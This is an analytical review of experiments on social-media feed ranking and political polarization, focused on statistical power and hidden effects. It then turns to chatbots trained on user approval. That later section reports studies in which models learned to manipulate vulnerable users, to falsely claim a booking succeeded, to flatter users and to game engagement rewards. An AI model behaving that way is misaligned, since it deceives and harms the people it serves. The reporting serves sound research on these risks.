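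| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit | 3 to 4 months | Polarization down 0.027 SD | No |

Only Allcott and colleagues surveyed people more than about two weeks after the treatment ended, so the other experiments provide very little evidence about whether a change would last.

### The smallest effect a study can expect to find

Each estimate would have been a little different if the researchers had recruited different people. The standard error measures how much estimates vary in this way. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

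A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, because half of the estimates would fall below it. For an 80 percent chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The total, 2.8 standard errors, is the minimum detectable effect. With *n* people in each of two groups, it is

2.8 × √(2/n) SD

With 10,000 people per group, that is about 0.04 SD. Halving it takes four times as many people.

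Researchers can also improve precision by adjusting for what people said before the experiment. Nyhan and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD for affective polarization, about half what the formula gives for a study of their size.

The X experiment was much less precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for its attitude index, 0.04 to 0.21 SD, spans 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.043 SD. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 0.12 SD, the same size as the observed effect. Gauthier and colleagues write that their sample was large enough to detect significant effects, but a significant result doesn't show that a study was large enough, because small studies can also get one, sometimes by luck.

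When a small true effect does produce a statistically significant result, the estimate tends to be too large. In this study, an estimate had to exceed 0.085 standard deviations to be significant, so a true effect smaller than that could reach significance only if chance inflated the estimate.

| True effect | Chance of a significant positive result | Average of those significant estimates |
|---|---|---|
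| 0.03 SD | 10% | 0.11 SD |
| 0.06 SD | 28% | 0.11 SD |
| 0.12 SD | 79% | 0.14 SD |
| 0.20 SD | Over 99% | 0.20 SD |

A published estimate of 0.12 SD is therefore unsurprising even if the true effect is half that size. The P value of 0.004 makes an effect of zero hard to believe, but its size is much less certain. The exaggeration comes from noticing only significant results. Someone who would have paid as much attention to a null result has no reason to lower the estimate, but a null result from 1,206 people probably wouldn't have attracted much attention.

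The same problem is worse for the final survey by Piccardi and colleagues. They found that demoting hostile posts had an effect of 2.1 degrees, with an interval of 0.15 to 4.06. That interval implies a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 degrees, which is larger than the effect they found.

### Finding no effect and ruling out a large one

"No significant effect" means that the confidence interval includes zero, but a small study's interval also includes many other values. If a study with 100 people per group produced an estimate of exactly zero, its interval would still run from about −0.28 to 0.28 SD. The ends of the interval show which effects a study rules out.

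Some of Meta's experiments do well by this standard. The ads experiment ruled out effects above 0.043 SD on affective and issue polarization, and above 0.024 SD on how favorably people saw Trump. Allcott and colleagues ruled out effects above 0.04 SD on issue polarization. Their Facebook result for affective polarization rules out less, because the interval includes a reduction of 0.062 SD, equal to about three years of growth at the average American rate since 1978.

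Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.1 SD on seven measures. On 18 other outcomes, they could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 SD, so they could have missed one as large as the effect on X. Their minimum detectable effect was much smaller, at 0.019 SD, but that figure is for a single measure in the unweighted sample. The 0.1 SD bounds were calculated after the researchers weighted participants to resemble Facebook's users, which usually makes estimates less precise.

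Effects too small for these experiments to detect can still matter. The ads results cannot rule out that an extra $1,000 of presidential advertising gains a candidate as many as 30 net votes. An earlier study estimated a gain of about six for television ads, so the campaigns may have been right to buy the ads.

A small average shift can also have a larger effect at the extremes. If a feed moved everyone 0.04 standard deviations in the same direction, the share of people more than two standard deviations from the old average on that side would rise from 2.3 to 2.5 percent, which is a tenth more people.

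### Everyone else's feed stayed the same

These experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while almost everyone they knew went on using the platforms as before. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, point out that participants' friends, families, politicians and news sources were still influenced by social media.

Comparing individuals can miss most of an effect that spreads between friends. In 2010, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users to test messages that encouraged voting. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages led about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 indirectly, through their friends. Measuring only the direct effect on recipients would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes.

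Nobody has shown that political attitudes spread between friends the way voting does. If they did, an individual effect of 0.03 SD would become about 0.17 SD once everybody's feed changed. But it is probably easier to get a friend to vote than to change what she thinks of the other party, and the indirect effect on voting was limited to close friends.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that news organizations might change what they cover if many people left Facebook at once. Paying scattered individuals to leave can't reproduce that effect.

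Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default, which would change the feeds of users, their friends and the creators they follow at the same time. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes this as a possible trial for other markets. But without a randomly chosen comparison group, it will be hard to separate the effect of the feeds from whatever else happens in Australian politics. Users will also still have the follow lists they built under the old ranking.

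### Attitudes that were already settled

Iyer and Schroeder also argue that surveys of stable attitudes rarely respond to short product changes. They cite an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample than the 2020 experiments, in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on well-being or on how meaningful people found their experience. Facebook's researchers concluded they probably couldn't rely on such general questions, and suggested asking about specific experiences with content instead.

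When three months of a very different feed leave people's attitudes unchanged, the simplest explanation is that those attitudes are hard to change, although an insensitive survey could miss an effect. Asking more often about bad experiences would show whether the feed was unpleasant, not whether it changed attitudes.

Undecided voters should be easier to influence, but the ads experiment found no significant difference between the effects on them and on everyone else. However, undecided voters had also been seeing fewer political ads. On X, opinions about current events shifted while partisanship and affective polarization didn't, as you'd expect if newer attitudes are easier to change than settled ones.

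### Small effects that add up or wear off

A small effect after three months could grow into a large one. Suppose a feed adds 0.01 SD to a user's polarization each month, and some share of the accumulated change persists from one month to the next.

| Share that survives each month | After 3 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030 SD | 0.60 SD |
| 95% | 0.029 SD | 0.19 SD |
| 50% | 0.018 SD | 0.02 SD |

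The differences between these cases after three months are too small for any experiment in the first table to detect, but after five years the largest effect is 30 times the smallest.

The historical record rules out the top row for most people. An extra 0.01 SD a month is 0.12 SD a year, nearly six times the average growth in American affective polarization since 1978. So many Americans use ranked feeds that an effect this large would have made polarization rise much faster than it did, unless something else was pushing it down.

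A slower buildup is harder to exclude. If feeds were adding 0.021 SD a year, enough to account for growth at the average rate, three months without them would make only a 0.005 SD difference. Nyhan and colleagues would have needed about 13 times as many participants to detect that reliably. Feeds can't explain the whole trend, since it began decades before they existed, but we can't tell from these experiments whether feeds have kept it going.

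Checking whether a small effect lasts is even harder. If an effect of 0.03 SD fades by half, detecting the remaining 0.015 SD takes about 70,000 people per group by the formula above. Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization in December. But even in November, their Facebook experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.044 SD or larger, so the December result doesn't show whether a 0.03 SD effect had lasted or disappeared.

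### Strong effects on a few people

Subgroup analyses may miss the rare users who respond strongly. Nyhan and colleagues defined their subgroups by traits such as ideology, digital literacy and previous exposure to political content, and the most susceptible people may not share any of them.

Even if researchers could identify the most susceptible 1 percent of Nyhan and colleagues' 23,377 participants, they would have only about 117 people per group. The minimum detectable effect would be 0.37 SD, so feeds could be changing those people a good deal without the experiment detecting it.

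In the ads experiment, removing political ads had no significant effect on any of the main attitudes among the quarter of participants with the highest predicted exposure to them. This counts against the idea that heavy exposure is enough to change people. It is weaker evidence about the most extreme cases, because exposure was so uneven. The median Facebook user in the comparison group saw about 9 political ads a week, while a user at the 99th percentile saw 175.

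### What ranking does to the people who post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have focused on viewers and neglected the people who write the posts. Ranking gives some messages a large audience, and people who post learn which messages spread and write more like them. Over time this changes what there is to read. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment" and thinks it could do serious harm even if short experiments on persuasion give mixed results.

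If ranking algorithms change what users want by changing what people post, the experiments could not have detected it. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned to write for a ranked one. Both groups see such posts, so most of the posts' influence cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

Munger, whose supply-and-demand account of YouTube also stressed creators, made a similar objection to Meta's experiments. Munger thinks the audience's feedback to creators is by far the largest effect of social media, and that looking for effects on individual users is a habit left over from the age of broadcasting. But that ranking comes from Munger's own model, and nobody has measured it.

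There is good evidence that engagement ranking rewards particular kinds of posts. Iyer and Schroeder write that Facebook found fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation after it removed some engagement incentives. Facebook later stopped optimizing political content for comments and reshares. But ranking misinformation lower in the feed would also reduce views of it, even if people kept writing the same posts.

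The evidence that posters respond is thinner. Iyer and Schroeder point to statements by politicians and publishers, and to the experience of civil society groups. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop between users' behavior and what the ranking makes visible, and finds that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. The model shows that the loop is possible but can't establish how strong it is on a real platform.

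The closest experimental evidence is the study that hid toxic posts from people for six weeks, after which their own posts became less toxic. But those people were reacting to what they read, whereas Clementson's claim is about what attracts an audience. A platform could test that claim by randomizing creators instead of viewers. It could choose half its creators at random, stop counting predicted replies when ranking their posts, and compare what the two halves were posting six months later.

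A change in the supply of posts would also not show whether users' tastes had changed. If the posts on offer become angrier, Dana will read angrier posts even if her tastes stay the same.

### How much repeated small results should count

Any one of these explanations may be correct, but together they can be used to dismiss almost any null result. Several research teams have repeatedly found small estimates across several platforms, and anyone who relies on these explanations should count that as evidence too.

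Even leaving Facebook altogether has modest effects. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools its results with those of earlier deactivation experiments and finds an average gain in well-being of 0.05 SD. Research on false beliefs is similar. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and that a survey that followed American adults in 2016 found no clear relation between Facebook use and political misperceptions.

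Combining small estimates can also reveal an effect that none of them established alone. In a rough precision-weighted average of Allcott and colleagues' Facebook and Instagram results, leaving a platform reduced affective polarization by 0.03 SD, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.053. The interval excludes zero, but this is one outcome among eight and nobody planned the calculation in advance. The interval also excludes reductions much larger than 0.05 SD over five weeks.

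Null and small results are weaker evidence against large effects when the studies share the same weaknesses. Suppose someone thinks large and small effects are equally likely. She expects an experiment to produce a small estimate 95 percent of the time if effects are small, and 50 percent of the time if they are large, because the experiment might fail to detect a large effect. One small estimate lowers her probability of large effects from 50 to 34 percent. Six independent ones would lower it to 2 percent. But if all six experiments would miss a large effect for the same reason, the last five add no evidence, and her probability should stay at 34 percent.

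Meta's experiments provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they share a country, an election and a company. Bagchi and colleagues also showed that emergency measures changed Facebook's normal feed during some of the experiments. The other experiments add more because their weaknesses differ. Gauthier and colleagues switched an algorithm on as well as off, Stray and colleagues altered feeds without the platforms' help, and Liu and colleagues built their own version of YouTube. Together, these results make it hard to believe that ranked feeds quickly cause large changes in the average adult's broad political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence against slow changes, or changes that work through what other people post, because nearly all of the studies would miss these for the same reasons.

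## Chatbots trained on user approval: what the recommender record predicts

Chatbots, like feeds, learn from how people react to them. Developers train them on human approval, which they collect from paid annotators, from users who tap a thumbs-up and, in some products, from whether people come back. This raises a broader version of Russell's claim, that a system constrained by human feedback may learn to change the people who give it.

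The experience with feeds is somewhat reassuring. Platforms optimized feeds for engagement for more than a decade, with billions of users, and when researchers altered those feeds, most attitudes changed by a few hundredths of a standard deviation or by no detectable amount. The usual objection is that those recommenders were mostly myopic and that nobody designed them to change attitudes.

Myopia is a good objection, since a recommender trained only on short-term rewards may not learn to change what users want for later gains, but it applies less well to newer recommenders. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest has deployed longer-term rewards in several parts of its product, including one that applies when users take up something beyond their established interests.

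The lack of a target is a weaker objection. Developers don't generally train chatbots to change attitudes either, and Russell's argument doesn't depend on anyone intending the change.

Lasting effects may be easier to find in how much people want to use an app than in their political attitudes. A person's views on immigration probably have little effect on how often she clicks, so changing them would do little to increase engagement. Her urge to open the app has a large effect. In the experiments, people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook for several weeks still used it less after they came back. By analogy, a chatbot trained on approval should change how much people want to talk to chatbots well before it changes how they vote.

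Tools built to persuade are a separate case. In a 2021 online debate about recommenders, an AI safety researcher doubted that ranking by engagement polarizes people as a side effect, but was confident that developers could eventually build AI that persuades people if they tried. Another participant expected AI to make propaganda more effective and more common. The researcher replied that this forecast also assumes, among other things, that such tools would work very well and that AI built to counter propaganda would not.

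The feed experiments mostly measured side effects. The closest they came to testing deliberate persuasion was removing political ads, which made no detectable difference. A chatbot trained on user approval falls between the two because its developers may have no message to promote, but it can write persuasive text, and training can reward it for doing so.

### What changes when the system can talk

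Six differences between feeds and chatbots affect how far the record of one can predict the other.

| | Feed recommender | Chatbot | Expected effect on people, compared with a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Picks existing posts | Writes a new reply for each person | Larger |
| Training horizon | Mostly the next few actions, sometimes weeks | Mostly one reply or conversation, sometimes days | About the same |
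| Memory of the user | A log of clicks and views | Past conversations, including what the user confided | Larger in theory, with little evidence so far |
| Dialogue | The user can only react | The user can object and get an answer | Larger |
| Source of feedback | Actions by nearly every user | Ratings by annotators and a few users | Smaller with annotators, larger with users |
| Competing influences | Many authors in one feed, plus the outside world | One voice, plus the outside world | Larger on private matters, similar on public ones |

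A recommender can shift someone's opinion only with posts that already exist, whereas a chatbot can write an argument on the spot and write another if the person objects. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat raised people's warmth toward the other party by 9.75 points, though only about a fifth of the effect remained after a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgments after two weeks, but with only 47 people at follow-up.

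Giving a chatbot memory has made surprisingly little difference so far, even though memory seems like an obvious advantage for a system that could profit from changing its user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long personal survey, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but about equally with all three versions, though five days gave the version with memory little to remember. People may have revealed slightly more to that version, which could make later targeting easier.

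Nyhan and colleagues partly attributed the small effects of Facebook's feed to competition from other sources. A chatbot's remarks about an election also compete with other sources, but someone who asks only a chatbot whether to leave her partner gets no second opinion.

The timing of feedback matters too. People click on a video before watching it, but they rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

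### Which Bob should the system please?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why that timing matters. Training methods usually treat a person's reward function, the rule that scores a system's actions, as fixed. Carroll and colleagues, again including Russell, let it depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system can change.

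In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. Suppose each step is a day, and the original Bob scores a day without conspiracy theories at 0. The value of ten days of conspiracy theories then depends on which Bob is judging.

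| Whose scores count | Total for ten days |
|---|---|
| The original Bob's, throughout | −1,000 |
| Those of whoever Bob is each day | +800 |
| The converted Bob's, throughout | +1,000 |

The original Bob would want none of it, even for the days after his conversion, while the converted Bob would want all of it, including the first day, so no policy is best for both.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods build in one of these answers without anyone having chosen it. A recommender that adds up engagement over time scores each day by what Bob wants that day. By that measure, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two days and comes out ahead from the third. Training on ratings that people give afterward is closest to asking Bob once he has been converted, and by that measure even one day of influence comes out ahead.

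A short training horizon is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem. A chatbot that learns only from the rating of its latest reply can still gain by changing the person who gives the rating, if one reply is enough to do so. Most single replies won't turn anyone into a conspiracy theorist, but many can make a reader feel flattered or wrongly reassured.

A developer could instead record the original Bob's preferences and stick to them, which protects him here. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer asked, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Always trusting the earlier self doesn't work either, because the same numbers could describe piano lessons that a child hates on the first day and loves from then on.

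Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. The most cautious rule allows only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as having no system. For Bob, that means leaving him alone. They conclude that every rule either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Their invented examples are enough to prove that a rule can fail, but not to show how often it would. They also point out that people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

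### What models have learned from approval

Two of the same researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, then worked on an experiment with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the ratings and began the next round with the new version.

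The chatbot began with ordinary safety training and behaved well in most settings. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage users' harmful plans if they rewarded it for doing so, to agree with extreme political views, and to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

In another version, only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from what it knew about them, and it treated everyone else properly. Unlike the recommender in the two-item example, a chatbot can often tell which users a tactic will work on, because people describe themselves to it. An average over all users could easily miss harm to 2 percent of them, which was also a weakness of the feed experiments.

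Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

The experiment is weaker evidence that chatbots will learn to change what people want. The users who rewarded encouragement had already told the chatbot what they wanted to do, and the political users already held their opinions. The chatbot mostly learned which users would reward bad behavior, rather than how to change what users wanted. In the one exception, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to push them toward it. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic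 because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Training covered only one or two turns, and attempts to train on up to ten turns were too unstable to make the behavior significantly worse.

Companies have since trained on approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which of its assistant's replies users would give a heart emoji. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. Meta then rewarded the assistant for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 percent but made the assistant less helpful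 by Meta's measure.

The assistant's tone became bubblier. When hearts were weighted too heavily, it also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often give a heart when they say goodbye. This easy trick probably leaves the user's preferences unchanged. Optimizing for a higher score will tend to produce such tricks before it produces ways to change users' tastes.

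In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update flattered users. The company later said that a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Direct approval is only one of the signals that companies use. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found signals from users too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied on trained annotators, who ranked replies from most to least engaging. They also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4 percent on one measure.

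Annotators are harder to manipulate than users in one respect. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. But Meta asked its annotators to judge engagement, so its goal was already close to a recommender feed's.

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behavior, including whether a person would come back days later. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of combining these predictions on simulated users. Selecting replies only by predicted return visits produced less than half the retention gain of a mixture of signals, while selecting them only by how much users were predicted to agree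 produced 95 percent of the mixture's gain.

So the system could get most of the benefit of a long horizon by pursuing agreement in the next few messages. Users in those simulations also wrote shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues think happened because users were disclosing less, not because they were improving. They chose the mixture for the real product partly to avoid this, and it increased retention in a live test. They argue that people have to return to benefit from the chatbot, but they couldn't measure symptoms in a test of that size.

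Assistants can also keep personal details between conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues mention settings for this in Gemini and ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertising gives a company a reason to value the time users spend on its product even when the users don't, as it has with feeds.

### Weeks of conversation

If the prediction from feeds is right, regular chatbot use should make people want chatbots more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test so far. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed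 to have feelings and expressed interest in the user.

Kirk and colleagues distinguished liking a chatbot from wanting it. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about ending their conversations, by about 2 points a week on average and by more with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people with warm versions were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. People who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

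A month of conversations with warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and very warm ones put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warm, not far below the level with the largest effects.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23 percent of people wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But 25 percent would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, so the figure alone is weak evidence of dependency. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

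People who used the warm versions for a month were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI in general really is conscious. This effect didn't appear after a single conversation. But the warm versions claimed to have feelings, so some of these people may just have believed what the chatbot told them.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, that measured whether people would choose a chatbot over other people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, nonpersonal topics or anything they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both.

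| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Nonpersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This resembles the fixed-menu test for Dana, since everyone answered the same questions before and after. A general trend toward AI is also an unlikely explanation, given the difference between topics. However, the groups started at different levels, which Shi and colleagues adjusted for, and the final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

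Some of the change probably came from learning. In the same researchers' shorter experiments, people who spent five minutes telling a chatbot about an emotional experience found it more supportive than they had expected. Someone who learns that ChatGPT is supportive may choose it more often without wanting anything new from a conversation. Learning less easily explains why fewer people would choose a human, unless they were comparing the two.

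In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of chatbots affirming users' views, which training on user approval seems to reward. For three weeks, 1,364 American participants either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the affirming chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, so any effect was on how they felt about that time.

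In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices would push it toward the style that made people less satisfied with everyone else.

Not every trial found that chatbots displace human contact. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chatbot conversations with daily word games over three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After one week and after two weeks, the chatbot users wanted more contact with other people than the word-game players did. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), an earlier report on the ChatGPT trial, says participants were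 slightly less lonely at the end but also socialized slightly less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT, so the changes in loneliness and socializing could have come from the holidays or the season.

Evidence over longer periods is much weaker. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose while their positive feelings about it faded. This looks like wanting without liking, but the study had no comparison group, and people may have come to rely on AI because their jobs required it.

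The randomized trials mostly support the prediction that chatbots change people's appetite for chatbots. They don't show that the change lasts, because Kirk, Shi and Ibrahim and their colleagues took their final measurements when the weeks of conversation ended. Most of the feed experiments have the same weakness. None of these chatbot trials trained a chatbot on its participants' reactions. They show how people respond to warmth and flattery from a chatbot, while the work by Han, Zhu and Williams and their colleagues shows that training can favor both traits. No one has yet followed the same users from the training of a chatbot on their reactions through to any change in what they want.

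Liking and wanting can move in opposite directions, so which chatbot a company's training favors depends on which of the two it measures. Ratings from first conversations exaggerate a warm chatbot's appeal, and most of its advantage would disappear in ratings from the twentieth. But training on return visits might increasingly favor the warm version over the weeks, if growing attachment kept bringing people back to a chatbot they enjoyed less.
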